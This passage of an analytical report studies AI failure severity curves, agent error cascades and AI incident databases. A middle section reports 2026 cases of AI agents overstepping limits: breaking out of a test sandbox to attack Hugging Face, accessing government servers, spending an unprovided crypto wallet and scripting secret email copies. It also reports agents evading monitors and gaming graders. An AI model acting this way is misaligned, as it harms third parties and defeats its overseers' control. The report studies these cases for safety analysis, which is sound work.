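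By contrast, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, deliberately planted a single false claim in teams of agents and found that it could lead to widespread failure. Adding a layer that traces where claims in the agents' messages come from kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The experiment shows that errors can spread, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary mistakes do.

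These results are compatible, because how far an error spreads depends on how the agents are connected. The scores from the chain fell by about a fifth per handover. As a rough approximation, suppose an error has an 80% chance of surviving each handover. In a chain, where each agent passes its work to one other, $R$ is 0.8 and errors die out. If each agent passes its work to two others, $R$ is 1.6 and errors can spread through the whole team. A checker that caught half of the errors would bring $R$ back to 0.8.

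Using copies of one model makes large cascades more likely even if $R$ stays the same. Suppose each agent sends its output to four others, and each of those has a 20% chance of accepting an error, so $R$ is 0.8. If the four judge independently, the frequency of cascades starts to fall steeply at a size of about 34 failures. If they are copies that all accept the error or all reject it, the steep fall starts at about 135.

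Developers may be able to measure such differences before they deploy a system. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their input and used the results to predict how far errors would spread in six kinds of team. Across test conditions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual spread was 0.84 (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method.

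Unlike the grid simulations, all three experiments used real language models, but their teams and tasks were artificial, and they measured wrong answers rather than damage. There is little evidence from outside such tests, although many agents acted together when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Frequencies without dates

In these models, a large cascade starts like a small one. At $R = 1$, only about 10% of the cascades that reach ten failures go on to reach 1,000, and only 32% of those that reach 100 do. An insurer can therefore use a continuous curve to estimate how many large cascades to expect in a century, but not to predict whether a particular failure will become one.

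Above the critical point, warnings are more reliable. At $R = 1.1$, a cascade that reaches 100 failures has a 92% chance of never dying out. This agrees with Sornette's claim that dragon kings should be easier to predict than other large events. The warning may still come too late, since the first 100 failures in an automated system could take less than a second.

People can also monitor a system's condition instead of waiting for a cascade. In a sandpile, they could count the squares that hold three grains. In a power grid, they could estimate $R$, which Carreras and colleagues say a large utility can do from a single year of line outages. In teams of AI agents, they could similarly plant harmless errors at regular intervals and count how many other agents pass them on. A rising count would show that the danger had grown, but not when the next large failure would come.

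### Whether suppressing small failures lets stress build

If small failures relieve stress, preventing them could make large ones more likely. In forests, for example, putting out every small fire lets fuel accumulate. Dobson and colleagues report a simulation of a power grid in which operators became better at preventing further line failures while fewer than ten lines were overloaded. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent once the grid had adjusted to the change. Without small blackouts to prompt upgrades, growing demand had used up the spare capacity.

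The evidence from real systems is weaker. If stress built up over years in North American grids, blackouts should show some long-term memory. The Hurst exponent, which measures this memory, is 0.5 when there is none. Carreras and colleagues got 0.60 and 0.62 for the eastern grid but 0.46 and 0.53 for the western one, which is at most a mild effect in one of the two grids. The limited evidence from nuclear power after Chernobyl points the other way, since large accidents seem to have become rarer along with small ones.

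Kornbluth and colleagues also simulated a common safety rule, under which a grid must survive the loss of any single line. When they removed two lines at random, only about 3% of trials led to any further overload. The rule therefore made blackouts much less likely, but the cascades that did start often became large. However, their simulation left out the grid growth that caused the trouble in Dobson's.

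The disagreement is over whether people take more risks when failures become rarer. Fixing small AI failures should reduce the risk of large cascades if the systems otherwise stay the same. But if a company responds to each year with few incidents by removing human checks and connecting more agents, $R$ could rise while the number of incidents falls. The company could detect this by tracking permissions and connections as well as incidents.

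### Where a cascade stops

A cascade normally stops when it runs out of connected parts. The 2003 blackout in the north-east of North America cut power to 50 million people, but it didn't spread to the western grid. The largest blackout in the western record, in 1996, reached about a fifth of that grid's maximum, and neither grid has ever failed almost completely. Carreras and colleagues can't tell from blackout records whether an almost complete failure of even a single grid is merely rare or extremely unlikely.

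Smaller networks limit the damage from a failure and leave other networks able to help. Claims Journal's *Researchers Find Smaller Power Grids Could Reduce Blackout Risk* (2014) reports on another study by Carreras, Newman and Dobson, and quotes Newman explaining that blackouts in smaller grids are easier to fix because utilities can call on surrounding regions. If a single AI model did essential work everywhere and failed, there would be no unaffected region to help.

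To cause a global catastrophe, a cascade would probably have to spread from one network to others, for example from power to payments, water and hospitals. Two networks that each look safe can be critical together. Suppose each failure causes an average of 0.8 further failures in its own network and 0.2 in the other. An operator who counted only failures within one network would measure $R = 0.8$ and expect cascades to average five failures. Across both networks, $R$ is 1, and the average cascade size grows with the size of the combined system. AI agents that work across many companies and services could add links between networks without any operator noticing.

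Even a cascade that crossed every link would differ from a takeover, because broken power lines and crashed computers don't resist repair. The harm would depend largely on how many people suffered or died before services returned, and it could be enormous and still leave people in control. In the revolt that Christiano describes, a decision to disobey would spread between AI systems as each came to expect that enough others would join. The agent experiments tracked mistaken claims, so they don't provide an estimate of $R$ for the spread of disobedience.

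## Whether AI agents have caused incidents of middling severity

The three views disagree most about incidents that are worse than a minor mishap but less severe than a takeover. In 2026, AI agents caused enough serious incidents to allow a first test of the views.

Shah's 2020 list offers a rough scale with four steps: minor damage, acts comparable to crimes, major damage, and a failed takeover attempt. The middle two steps are incidents of middling severity. An incident counts against the gap view only if the agent acted deliberately, so an agent accidentally wrecking a database is not evidence for or against that view.

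### Incidents that users reported

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They relied on people who catch an AI system misbehaving and post the evidence on X.

The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained words that suggested scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, then scored each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert and for which ordinary error was a less plausible explanation. The 895 posts that scored 5 or more described 698 separate incidents.

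| Score | Incidents | Incidents with at least this score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 698 |
| 6 | 152 | 182 |
| 7 | 29 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

The score mostly measures how strong the evidence of scheming is, with the scope of the behaviour mixed in, so the last column should not be read as a severity curve. If each level did stand for the same multiple of harm, a power law would divide the column by the same factor at every step. The factors are 3.8, 6.1 and 30, so the counts fall faster than a power law at the higher scores. The instructions probably explain some of this, because they told the model to choose the lower score when unsure and to keep 9 for extremely rare cases.

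The score is a poor guide to harm. The only incident to score an 8 involved an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Several incidents with lower scores did far more damage. One agent deleted a production system that held two and a half years of student submissions, and another erased a user's entire drive. An agent managing a cryptocurrency treasury gave about \$270,000 to a stranger who had asked for far less. Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, caused a 13-hour outage. A lawsuit alleges that a chatbot validated the paranoid beliefs of a person involved in a murder-suicide.

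Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the more severe harms are hard to attribute to scheming. The deletions and the outage may have been mistakes, and the treasury agent was tricked. So up to March 2026, deliberate misbehaviour did little harm and serious harm came mostly from error, as the gap view predicts.

The total of 698 is sensitive to small error rates in Opus 4.6's scoring. The model gave a score of 5 or more to only 895 of the 183,420 posts it examined, or about 0.5%. If it had wrongly given such a score to 0.2% of the posts, about 370 of the 895 would be false alarms. The researchers compared its scores on 52 posts with those of two human reviewers. Agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.70 between the two reviewers. But 52 posts are far too few to detect an error rate of 0.2%.

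The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Several companies released new agents during those months, so there may just have been more agents in use. Whether agents became more likely to scheme can't be determined from posts on X, because that would require knowing how often agents behaved well.

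According to AI News, OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 model to review tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. Common kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, each affected less than 1% of runs, and the company had seen no scheming or sabotage in real use. The low rate is reassuring about any single run, but 1% of ten million runs would still be 100,000.

### Whether the incidents are getting worse

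The centre now runs this method continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with British government funding. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that the observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, 94% more than in June. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the rise as a record.

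The rise looks less dramatic over a longer period. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, but the original study had already found 10.0 a day in the month to 12 March. June was also quieter than usual, with about 158 incidents. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the year's total through July at more than 1,600, which leaves an average of roughly 220 a month from January to May. Unless the Observatory changed its method, July's rate was high but had been matched earlier in the year.

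The Observatory also claims that severity is rising. According to Profile.ru's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026), most cases did no catastrophic damage, but a growing share involved serious deception or deliberate violation of people's goals. This claim is about behaviour, and harm may not have risen with it. In one of the Observatory's examples, the harm was a missed gym class. An agent had removed a stranger from the waiting list, without its user's knowledge, so that the user could have the place.

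A change in severity would also be hard to detect from one month of data. In the original study, 4.3% of incidents scored 7 or more. At that rate, July would have had about 13 such incidents, and chance alone would produce 20 or more about 5% of the time.

### How far agents knowingly went

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ranks incidents in a way that suits the question better. By June 2026, its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It grades each case for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and *deception* (the steps it took to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within the bounds of its task, and in the highest it resists an active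 investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

These tiers nearly match the rule that a small event is a warning when it removes barriers against a large one. A harmless act can rank high if only close supervision would have stopped it.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. Some incidents approached what agents would need to set up a minimal *rogue deployment*, in which they operate outside their developer's control. METR judged that the agents were far from able to keep such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down.

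The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is. METR drew 18 cases from its own tests and picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21, including 13 about Claude Mythos Preview, came from Anthropic's published reports on its own models, so a company that reports its failures in detail looks worse than one that doesn't. An AI model also did the final grading. When METR warned that much more severe incidents could exist that companies had not reported or noticed, OpenAI's agents had already been misbehaving on outside websites for weeks.

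### The July attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

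The agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. They exposed a limited amount of private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI said customer data and service availability were unaffected.

Heavy activity by agents also knocked out an internal software service at OpenAI on 4 July, according to the company's timeline. OpenAI had rebuilt the service by 8 July, but agents regained unintended internet access the same day. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

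The outage was a precursor, much like the vapour releases at Texas City. It showed that agents could get past the barriers meant to contain them, and a week later the same kind of barrier failed in a larger event.

### Other serious cases

After the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that six of them, the earliest from April, involved unauthorised access to a total of three real organisations. In one case, malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a company that checked a sample of a few hundred would almost certainly have found none of the six.

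The institute also describes cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took 15 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the UK institute found no evidence of harm.

Several OpenAI agents reached government systems. One accessed non-public files on an internal Australian government server and wrote files to it. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that Australia began a forensic investigation. Another agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) lists this among 19 cases that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October.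 In another of those cases, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided and made a payment from it.

Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

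Outside researchers found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors (Fortune, 2026). When moderators began to delete the pages in June, at least one agent tried to keep the exchange going. Two days after its first report, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced related activity to other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. OpenAI said there was no clear standard for reporting such incidents (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). The public record therefore depends heavily on what each company chooses to disclose.

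Disclosures in the autumn involved more companies, but no incident was larger than the earlier ones. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment on 20 October in which about 40 agents tried to obtain confidential information from the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs, which ran the experiment, had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. It said they used Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

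*These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, describes incidents involving agents from Meta and xAI. In November, Meta employees reported that the company's agent, Muse, had read private messages without permission. Meta called its cases isolated and blamed several on hallucination. Researchers found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had made 31 failed attempts to reach company accounts, one after its owner had told it four times not to act on its own. These incidents matter because they happened in ordinary use, whereas most of the year's serious cases began in tests.

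Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* also describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic systems in November, a US cabinet secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. According to IBTimes UK, investigations instead pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

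### Where the cases fall on published scales

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios, and sorted them by how much harm they would do and how hard that harm would be to interrupt. It distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage that US agencies treat as a national-level event. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and ends in human extinction.

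*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, which runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of control have fundamentally failed. An incident reaches Level 2 when it moves from a test environment into real systems and shows several warning signs that point the same way. The institute itself put the Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK cases at Level 2. The other two placements in the table are judgements based on its definitions.

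| Scale | What it ranks | Place of the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shah's list | Seriousness of the act | Comparable to a crime, the second of four steps |
| Apollo Research | Harm, and difficulty of stopping it | Deviation, the lowest of three degrees |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Loss of control | Level 2 of 5 |

Whether AI agents have caused incidents of middling severity therefore depends on the scale. A severity curve measures harm, and by that measure the July attack was small. No company reported a death, a lasting outage or a loss close to that of a national-level disaster. On scales of behaviour, the attack was much more serious than a mishap, since a person who did the same would probably face criminal charges.

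Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that agents had taken control of "a large part of OpenAI" and that significant loss of control was already happening. The Institute for Security and Technology uses a stricter definition, which requires that operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. The OpenAI case does not meet that definition, because the company was eventually able to control what the agents did.

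### Causes that recur at different sizes

On the one-process view, small and large incidents should have the same causes. The institute found that agents in the July attack, the Anthropic cases and the UK tests all fixated on completing a task, or on appearing to complete it. In all three, some safeguards were switched off, the agents had a path to the internet, and there was no real-time monitoring. The hospital data case looks like a smaller version of the same failure.

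"Too focused on the task" could describe almost any agent that misbehaves, so this agreement alone is weak evidence. In September, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed a more specific cause, arguing that the automated systems that graded OpenAI's agents had probably rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which would make further cheating more likely. In the hospital data case, Forlini reports that the automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the agent's answers correct. If Bengio is right, better grading should reduce both small violations and large attacks, which developers can test.

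Ability also seems to have made a difference. According to the institute, earlier OpenAI models gave up at the same barrier the July agents met. So a similar inclination may have been harmless in a weaker model and seriously harmful in a stronger one, as the one-process view predicts. But a weaker model might also have given up because it was less persistent.

### What the agents were after

The agents' motives fit the gap view better. METR found that the July agents seemed more interested in how the test's scorer worked than in stealing the answers. None of the year's known cases was an attempt to gain lasting power. A defender of the gap view can therefore argue that all these agents fall under Kokotajlo's exception for AIs with short-term goals. An agent with long-term goals, if one existed, would have had strong reason to stay out of the attack.

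A harder test for the gap view is whether a capable agent misbehaves when it has good reason to expect that people will stop it, and few of the cases show this. In two of them, the agent had found grounds to treat the act as harmless or permitted. The Anthropic model that published malicious software wrote in its reasoning that the act would be a real attack on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged. The agent that spent someone else's cryptocurrency reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned."

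The agents on the German wiki come closer, because they continued after moderators began deleting their pages. But moderators could only delete pages, and the agents may not have connected deletions with the risk of retraining. Grok Bot kept trying after its owner refused, but its attempts look more like a failure to follow instructions than a gamble.

An attack on another company by 700 agents still counts against the gap view, because it is hard to call a minor mishap. OpenAI itself described the incident as a "warning shot," according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. Shah and Christiano expected AI systems to commit something like ordinary crimes long before they could take over the world, and the record supports them on that point. It does not refute the narrower claim that an AI with a hidden, long-term goal would wait before acting.

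The attack also bears on Hubinger's argument that copies of one model will behave alike. About 500 of the 1,200 agents (42%) did not join. If copies had exactly the same disposition, we would expect all or none of them to join. But at least two models took part, and agents with different tasks may not have had the same opportunity to join, so this is only weak evidence of the variety that would make warnings more likely.

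### What kept the harm small

The July attack met neither of the threshold view's two conditions, because people could still shut the agents down and contain the harm. But we can infer little from this about how close the threshold was. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until eight days after the attack began, and agents trying to spread as widely as possible could have used that time. The harm may have stayed small mostly because the agents were trying to understand a scorer, and only partly because anyone stopped them. Hugging Face also uses AI in its defences, and the institute warns that a less protected organisation could have suffered much more.

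According to Apollo's report, society enters a *state of vulnerability* when at least one AI system has enough ability, resources and access that a single malfunction could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. Society can move closer to this state without any incident, because the threshold depends on what systems could do if they went wrong.

Amodei's warning in September relies on the same distinction. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of \$270 billion would be a million times the \$270,000 that the treasury agent gave away and, if the exponent from the cyber insurance claims applied, about 27,500 times rarer. That calculation assumes a fixed curve, but Amodei expects more capable agents to move the whole curve, and one year of incidents can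 neither confirm nor refute that.

A drop in incidents over the next year would be hard to interpret. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and tests, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. These changes should mean that fewer agents reach outside systems, even if agents are just as inclined to try. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If she is right, a drop could also mean that companies were missing more incidents.

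OpenAI's records of the attack could be more informative than another year of incident counts. They might show whether any of the 500 agents that stayed out tried to alert a human, as Christiano's account suggests some would. They might also show which agents joined only after reading messages from others. Dividing the number of these agents by the total that joined would give a first estimate of $R$ for the spread of misconduct between agents.

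## What AI incident databases show about severity

The incidents that AI agents caused in 2026 are a small part of the public record. Databases now hold thousands of AI incidents, from wrong answers to fatal crashes, and are the natural source for an AI severity curve. Nobody appears to have published such a curve for deaths or money lost. The databases lack the necessary numbers, and the way incidents reach them would distort any curve fitted today.

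### How the records are made

The AI Incident Database depends on people who submit news articles and other documents. Editors check the submissions and group those about the same event into one entry. Anyone can contribute, but Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the first 5,866 submissions, mostly after happening to read about an incident.

The database held 1,597 records on 27 July 2026, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (Help Net Security) puts its yearly totals at 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. New entries don't always describe recent events. Editors added 109 between February and April 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) notes that some were for events outside those months.

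The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Monthly incidents reached 435 at the start of 2026.

The two databases overlap only partly. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged them with a third public collection, AIAAIC, and removed duplicates and reports without actual harm. Of the 9,001 incidents that remained, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor and had no match in the other two.

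The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate incidents collected by the AI Incident Database. Its *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an earlier version with ten categories. In that version, the model first summarised the reports and listed the harms, then rated the harms without seeing the reports, because commentary in them had skewed its ratings. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. The tracker's developers now say that the model agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but they have not yet published the supporting study.

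Growth in these counts is weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, attributes part of the rise to closer media attention (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Use is also growing. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans' chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about 33%. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data about its own users to every chatbot.

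### What the ratings can show

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, by Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, is the most detailed analysis of the tracker's ratings. It uses 1,498 incidents from a June 2026 export, rated from 0 to 5 in ten categories of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

The tracker places 1,166 incidents at its lowest level of financial loss and 10 at its highest, but the lowest level also includes incidents with no reported financial harm. A chatbot that insulted someone without costing anyone money could be among the 1,166, so that figure isn't a count of small financial losses.

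The ratings also can't provide a tail exponent, because they rank the levels without specifying the distance between them. At most 332 incidents have a financial rating of 2 or higher, about 33 times as many as have a rating of 5, but the exponent also depends on how much larger a loss must be to reach level 5 than level 2.

| Smallest loss at level 5, relative to level 2 | Implied tail exponent ($\mu$) |
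|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.76 |
| 1,000 times | 0.51 |
| 10,000 times | 0.38 |

Mylius says the scale has quantifiable criteria, so for some harms an analyst might be able to replace the levels with ranges in dollars or deaths. That would allow a rough fit, but it would give no information about sizes within the top level, where the three views disagree.

Ranked levels can show *concentration*, meaning how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels. Giudici and colleagues measure this with versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They find that environmental harm is the most concentrated category, and they suggest that highly concentrated categories may deserve closer attention. However, their main index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, and environmental harm scores 0.461, so nearly all incidents must share one environmental rating.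 That rating is almost certainly the lowest, because environmental harm also ranks last on a separate score that rises with severity. Giudici and colleagues do warn that a high index doesn't by itself mean greater severity, and in this case it means that hardly any incident did notable environmental harm.

Errors in the ratings make severe incidents look more common than they are. Suppose the true numbers at four levels, from least to most severe, are 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, and that the model places 10% of incidents one level too high and 10% one level too low wherever the scale allows. The recorded numbers are then 910, 181, 18 and 2. The counts at the upper three levels nearly double because each level has ten times as many incidents as the one above it, so more incidents are wrongly moved up than down.

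*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that 96% of self-driving incidents were "Negligible" or "Minor", but it had only 75 such incidents and used a rating of their impact on national security as a stand-in for severity. That rating can miss serious harm, because a crash that kills a pedestrian may have almost no effect on national security.

### The nearest things to a fitted curve

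*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) comes closest to fitting severity curves for AI, but its data are errors in the test answers of 21 language models, which do no harm unless someone acts on them. A stretched exponential fit best for 13 models, a power law with a cutoff for four, and an exponential for the other four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal was the best fit for any model. The errors had only eight possible severity scores above zero, and according to the paper, such a scale can't support claims about the far tail.

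Insurance researchers have less evidence than their language may suggest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses grow, and that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done about extreme risks. It makes this forecast without fitting a curve to loss data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares its range of hypothetical losses with real cyber and software losses, which run from small customer disputes to billion-dollar failures of payment systems. It does not use those records to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims.

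Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched hundreds of millions of news articles for *RiskNet*, identified 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents, and grouped them into 54,386 incidents. The number of reports per incident follows a heavy-tailed power law with an exponent of 2.53. This distribution measures news coverage rather than harm, because an incident with 100 reports may have done less harm than one with a single report.

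The exponent is ambiguous even as a description of news coverage. Zhang and colleagues call it $\alpha$, which usually refers to the density, but they present it with a plot of exceedance probabilities. If $\alpha$ is a density exponent, the tail exponent $\mu$ is 1.53, and an incident with a thousand times as many reports is about 39,000 times rarer. If $\alpha$ is the tail exponent, such an incident is about 39 million times rarer.

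Inferring harm from reports requires knowing how fast coverage grows with harm, which nobody has measured. Suppose $\mu$ is 1.53 for reports. The news data are then compatible with either a finite or an infinite average harm. If coverage grows in proportion to harm, $\mu$ is also 1.53 for harm, and the average is finite. If coverage grows only as the square root of harm, $\mu$ for harm is 0.77, and the average is infinite unless something caps the harm.

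The grouping method may also have shaped the tail. For each report, the software ran two searches for possible matches, each returning 150 candidates. The largest incident in the collection has 151 reports, one more than each search returned. This may be a coincidence, since the two searches together could return up to 300 different candidates, but it suggests the method limited how large an incident could get. The rule for merging reports mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues required every report in a group to match every other. When they tried a looser rule that let two reports be joined through a third, more than 260,000 reports merged into a single group.

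### How missing small incidents fatten the tail

Even if a database recorded every loss in dollars, it would miss most small losses, because someone has to notice an incident, recognise it as an AI failure and report it before the database can include it. Dramatic incidents are more likely to be included. Atherton told Booth that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience.

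The table shows a hypothetical year with 100,000 incidents that each cost at least \$1,000. Their true costs follow a power law with $\mu = 1$. The chance that an incident reaches the database roughly triples with each tenfold increase in cost.

| Loss | Incidents that happen | Share recorded | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 to \$10,000 | 90,000 | 1% | 900 |
| \$10,000 to \$100,000 | 9,000 | 3% | 270 |
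| \$100,000 to \$1 million | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| \$1 million to \$10 million | 90 | 30% | 27 |
| \$10 million or more | 10 | 100% | 10 |

Of the database's 1,297 incidents, 397 cost at least \$10,000, 127 at least \$100,000, 37 at least \$1 million and 10 at least \$10 million. The count falls by a factor of only three or four with each tenfold rise in cost, which gives an exponent of about 0.53. Extending this curve from \$10 million to \$10 billion would overestimate the number of losses of that size by a factor of 26.

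The recorded incidents still lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the plot gives no hint that anything is wrong. In general, if the chance of being recorded grows as the $r$-th power of the loss, then

$$\mu_{\text{recorded}} = \mu - r$$

for as long as that chance stays below 100% and $r$ is smaller than $\mu$. In the example, $r$ is about 0.5. Above the size where the database catches everything, the recorded curve returns to the true slope. Someone who knew that size could fit only the incidents above it, but here that would leave just ten. Someone who didn't know it could mistake the change of slope for a cutoff, and conclude that the largest losses are rarer than they really are.

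This is probably the most important distortion in AI incident data, because the databases rely so heavily on news. It also means a heavy tail in the current record would be weak evidence that AI harms are heavy-tailed.

### Other distortions, and which way they push

Large incidents can enter a database more than once. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, but journalists may return to a serious case months later, when someone sues or a court rules. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots were linked to self-harm and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three cases remained. If each duplicate kept the event's full death toll, the worst events would be counted several times and the tail would look heavier than it is.

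The AI Incident Database sometimes does the opposite and groups many harms into one entry. In the same search, 12 of its entries for 2025 matched, and a language model estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those came from two entries about broad patterns, one based on OpenAI's figures for users who show signs of suicidal thinking. An analyst who counted each entry as one event would record two very large events that are really collections of small ones, which again makes the tail look fatter.

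Companies could correct some of these errors, but they disclose little. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 incidents to 21 companies listed in the United States and read the companies' filings for the following year. The companies specifically identified only four incidents and mentioned only a legal consequence of another three. Even among the 42 more severe incidents, they disclosed only two. Allmendinger and colleagues used a larger sample and a different method and similarly found that companies themselves had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents.

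The few disclosures are useful because some give dollar amounts. Zillow reported an impact of about \$304 million, and General Motors reported one of about \$478 million at its driverless-car business, Cruise. But companies have to report only what would matter to investors, so a loss that would be serious for a small company may never appear in a much larger company's filings. A curve based on filings would therefore include large losses and hardly any small or medium ones, which would make the tail look heavier than it is.

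Secrecy can also have the opposite effect and make the tail look lighter, because large losses that never reach the press are missing from the data. Filings can't be used to check for such losses at private companies such as OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. It isn't clear which effect is stronger. Very large harms to the public are hard to hide, but OpenAI's delays in finding and disclosing what its agents had done show that serious misbehaviour can go unrecorded for months when it does little visible damage.

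Diffuse harms are almost entirely missing from the data. The MIT tracker rates single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. Mylius told Booth that disinformation and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any one incident but add up to significant harm. Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings also leave out most diffuse harms, covering the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society. One such harm was a change to Google's search results that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. If a harm spread across society counts as one very large event, leaving it out makes the tail look lighter than it is. This matters most for Kasirzadeh's accumulative path to catastrophe.

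Finally, the databases pool misuse with malfunction. Of the 1,498 incidents that Giudici and colleagues analysed, 567 involved malicious actors and 314 involved safety failures or other limitations of the AI system. Losses from fraud depend on what criminals can steal, while losses from malfunctions depend on what the systems control, so there is no reason to expect the same exponent for both. The pooled curve could therefore make malfunctions look more dangerous than they are, or hide a rare and dangerous kind of malfunction among thousands of scams. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors have grown eightfold since 2022, so the pooled curve would shift even if the curve for each kind of incident stayed the same.

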